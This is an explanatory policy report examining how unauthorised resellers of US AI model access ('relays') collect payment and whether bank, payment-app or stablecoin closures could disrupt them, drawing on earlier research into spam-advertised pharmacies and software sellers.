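Chinese relays usually take yuan through WeChat Pay or Alipay, sometimes into the operator's personal account. Relays that sell to customers elsewhere often accept cards or PayPal. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, describes a survey of 100 relays, 40% of which also accepted cryptocurrency. Most of it was stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The headline of *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型* (方承業, 2026),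 a Taiwanese news report, misreported this as 40% of transactions. The survey counted relays, so cryptocurrency's share of their sales could be much smaller.

| Payment method | Who could refuse it | What might make them act | What the seller could try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa or Mastercard | The seller's bank, its payment processor or the card network | Fines, or many disputed payments | Another bank or processor |
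| PayPal | PayPal | Complaints from providers or customers | An account in another name |
| Alipay or WeChat Pay | Ant Group or Tencent, which run them | Orders from Chinese regulators | Another person's account |
| Stablecoins | Exchanges, payment processors or the token's issuer | Sanctions, or evidence of theft | A new wallet or direct transfers |

There seems to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 of a payment company closing an AI reseller's account. Payment companies rarely announce such decisions, so some closures may have gone unnoticed. The best evidence on what closures would achieve comes from research on spam email that advertised cheap drugs, fake watches and pirated software.

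### Three banks behind most spam

In 2010, researchers led by a team at the University of California, San Diego set out to find which part of the spam business was hardest to replace. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, describe how they did it:

1. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam.
2. They visited the sites and worked out which businesses ran them.
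3. They placed more than 100 orders, paying for each with a different prepaid Visa card.
4. The company that issued the cards told them which bank had collected the seller's money.

Researchers obtained bank details for 76 purchases of spam-advertised goods, which had gone through only 13 banks. When they weighted the sellers by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, and one of the three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

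The 95% is a share of advertising, not sales, and a business that sends a lot of spam may still sell little. The figure also depends on the assumption that all of a seller's websites used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

Spammers could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and rent a server for about $30 a month. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, because a bank that collects card payments for a seller has to cover the refunds if customers dispute their payments after the seller has disappeared. Many banks therefore refuse businesses such as online pharmacies, and the rest investigate them first.

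Levchenko and colleagues kept placing test orders with spammers for four months after their main study. Many sellers changed banks, but only one of the banks they used had not appeared in the main study. The researchers proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. Identifying a seller's new bank through test purchases could take less time than the seller needed to open an account there.

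### What happened when brand owners complained

In June 2011, Visa increased its fines for banks that collected payments for illegal drugs and counterfeit goods. Brand owners could then buy a fake product online and send the evidence to Visa, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 networks of online pharmacies and 15 networks of shops selling pirated software. Over two years, they attempted 676 orders and completed 429, which went through 30 banks. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints that brand owners had made against the sellers' accounts. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

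When an account went out of use, the researchers recorded what happened to their next order from the same seller:

| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, after complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
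| Accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks but did not clearly stop the drug trade, since pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking orders after a complaint than without one. Software sellers were twice as likely to stop, but the 38% represents only six accounts.

The sellers' own statements are better evidence that the software trade collapsed. In late November 2011, one network told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that every network selling pirated software had closed. That was nearly true, but two continued to take payments.

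McCoy and colleagues attribute the collapse to the persistence of one software company, which targeted every seller and pursued each new account the sellers opened. As a result, even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept the sellers. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies' trade was larger and more profitable.

Losing an account was also expensive. Banks that accepted risky businesses might charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputes. Sellers who had to leave a bank often lost that money, in many cases more than $1 million.

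### How the spammers adapted

Some sellers tried to keep out test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy networks phoned customers to confirm their orders, and some demanded a photo of a driving licence or bank card. These checks also drove away real customers. After one network started asking new customers for identification, an advertiser complained that only about 10% of the orders were going through.

Others exploited the rule that only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. The two surviving software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling everyone else's. Pharmacies began replacing brand names such as Viagra with generic drug names.

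Sellers also lied to banks about their business. In 2010, about 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business. After Visa tightened its rules, almost half carried the wrong one, with some pharmacies describing themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. But banks would often close a misused account as soon as they learned of it, no matter who complained.

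Software sellers tried to avoid cards by taking PayPal and Bitcoin instead, but by all accounts neither kept them in business. Customers may be more willing to use cryptocurrency now than they were in 2012, so this result is weak evidence about how relays would fare without cards.

Similar pressure has affected booters, which sell cyberattacks by subscription. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that disrupting a payment system limited what booters could do and made it riskier for them to accept payments. Booters resemble relays more closely than pharmacies do, but payment pressure had not ended their trade by 2022, when the FBI seized dozens of them.

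### Relays that take cards or PayPal

Investigators could trace relays by making test purchases, as they did with spammers. One from any relay that Wu and colleagues audited would cost no more than $15. A relay that required identification to keep out test buyers would lose the customers who use it to avoid identity checks.

Getting the account closed would be harder. Visa's rules named the sale of counterfeit goods as a violation, but a relay that passes requests to the real Claude is not selling a counterfeit. It may only be breaking its contract with Anthropic. The complaint would be stronger if the relay used stolen keys or sold another model under Claude's name. A campaign based on counterfeiting rules would therefore remove only the relays that cheat their customers.

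A bank also cannot easily tell an illicit relay from a lawful aggregator such as OpenRouter, so the model provider would have to confirm that it had not approved the service. If only Anthropic complained, a relay could drop Claude and keep selling GPT, as the software sellers did with their products, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would need to complain together.

Relays might also find new banks more easily than spammers did, because banks treated online pharmacies as risky, while a relay looks like an ordinary software business and may not face the same high fees or withheld revenue. Nobody has published a study of which banks and payment processors serve relays. Researchers could identify them by repeating *Click Trajectories* with perhaps 100 small purchases.

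The number of targets could be a problem too. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports 80,000 in its headline and more than 10,800 in its summary. Both figures count servers, and one business may run several. Even if each of the 10,800 were a separate business, a $15 purchase from every one would cost only $162,000. The software campaign worked because it pursued every new account, and the staff needed to do that here would cost more than the purchases.

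If a relay stops taking cards, Western customers can buy from the provider or a lawful aggregator instead, so payment closures could turn some unauthorised use into paid use. Others, who came for the discount, would use less or switch to a cheaper model.

### Alipay and WeChat Pay

Payments for Chinese relays may be even more concentrated than payments for spam, since Alipay and WeChat Pay handle so much of the business. If both refused to serve relays, most operators would have to find a new way to collect money. But neither company has much reason to refuse, because customers who get a working service rarely complain and the payments cause the apps no obvious loss.

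Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, may want the same access for itself. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes reports that Chinese companies including Ant and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's restrictions.

Chinese law gives payment apps grounds to refuse most relays, because they skip the official filing required of public AI services. A regulator could order the apps to close these relays' accounts, but Qian thinks the government is not especially motivated to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models. A stricter policy would probably affect the large relays first. Small operators who collect money through personal accounts could ask a friend or relative to receive it instead, though an app could still notice many strangers paying the same person.

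American authorities have less influence over yuan payments between people in China than they had over the banks that served spammers. Those banks needed Visa to reach Western customers, but the yuan payments don't need any American company. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman's case for pursuing resellers with existing powers is therefore weakest for relays that take yuan, and according to another Lawfare article, government disruption is likely to have limited effect in any case. The US government could threaten to sanction Ant or Tencent, but that would be a drastic response to sellers who may have only a few hundred customers each.

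### Cryptocurrency, exchanges and sanctions

A relay that lost Alipay and WeChat Pay could ask for stablecoins, but many Chinese customers would find them hard to buy. China prohibits the formal channels for exchanging yuan for stablecoins, so people turn to private dealers. *Walking the Tightrope* (Lai, Lin and Ding, 2025), a study of this market based on 43 interviews and 536 court decisions, found weak legal protection for the deals and strict enforcement of money-laundering rules. A student who spends $7 a month on a relay might decide stablecoins are not worth the trouble.

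A determined buyer can still get stablecoins. International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reports a Chainalysis finding that users in mainland China moved the $104 billion directly between one another. The total covers every kind of payment, so it is evidence that the route exists but doesn't measure how much of the money went to relays.

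Stablecoins are less anonymous than cash because anyone can read the record of transfers. According to 方承業, relays often collect payments through custodial services, which hold customers' tokens for them, or through outside processors. Chainalysis, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says investigators can use the transfers to link relays, customers and processors. A processor that serves many relays would be a more useful target than any one relay's wallet.

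Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are Chinese rise in the days after a new American model comes out, though it says it cannot confirm the cause. If relay customers are responsible, freezing a processor's funds would do the most damage in those days.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens even if the owner keeps them in a private wallet. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that Tether, the issuer of the most widely used stablecoin, has frozen addresses linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. Tether could plausibly do the same to a relay that sells stolen access, but probably not to a seller who shares a paid subscription in breach of contract. Chainalysis describes the whole trade as evading American export controls, but the rules that keep Chinese customers off Claude come mainly from Anthropic, and an issuer might not freeze money to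 enforce another company's terms.

Sanctions would give exchanges and issuers a firmer reason to act. If the US Treasury named a reseller and its wallets, American companies would have to stop dealing with them. But the reseller could create a new wallet in minutes, so sanctions would work better against a large processor than a small relay. Chainalysis' *Crypto Sanctions* (2026) reports that the volume of state-driven sanctions evasion rose 694% in 2025. That figure mostly concerns countries such as Russia and Iran, which have far more resources than a reseller, but it shows that sanctions alone don't stop cryptocurrency payments.

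Pressure on exchanges has also moved illicit money elsewhere. CoinGeek quotes Chainalysis as saying that criminals' use of centralised exchanges to launder money declined, "potentially because exchanges can freeze funds", while Chinese-language laundering networks grew.

Relays also use cryptocurrency to pay providers. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into payment cards that draw on a cryptocurrency balance. Some issuers did not ask for identification or failed to check it properly, and some advertised this as a benefit. Visa and Mastercard let these issuers join their networks, so the two companies could require better checks without China's help. Some issuers already cap payments to certain companies. Such limits would hurt relays that buy subscriptions, but not those that run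 on stolen keys.

### What a payment closure costs a relay

Higher payment losses raise a relay's costs only slowly. In the earlier example of a $100 account, if a bank charged 10% and the seller lost another 10% in withheld revenue, the break-even price would rise only from 8.4 to 10 cents per dollar of face value. The seller would have to lose 43% of payments before the break-even price reached the usual relay price of 14 cents. Even that loss would hardly matter to a seller with a stolen key that provides $100,000 of use.

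Withheld revenue would also hurt a relay less than a pharmacy. The relay in the earlier example takes in $2,100 a month from 300 customers paying $7 each. If a bank withheld 10% of that for six months and then closed the account, the relay would lose $1,260. That is more than a month and a half of its $795 monthly profit, but far less than the $1 million or more that many spammers lost.

Moving to cryptocurrency could even reduce f, because customers cannot reverse a cryptocurrency payment through their bank. Customers who paid by card and received a cheaper model than they had paid for could dispute the charge, but those who paid in stablecoins would depend on the seller for a refund.

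Losing customers would do the most damage. If only a fifth of the relay's 300 customers were willing to pay in stablecoins, its monthly profit would fall from $795 to $159, assuming it could buy fewer accounts to match. If no other relay lost Alipay, the other 240 customers could pay a different relay the same afternoon. They would have to choose between stablecoins and giving up resold access only if Alipay and WeChat Pay refused most relays at about the same time.
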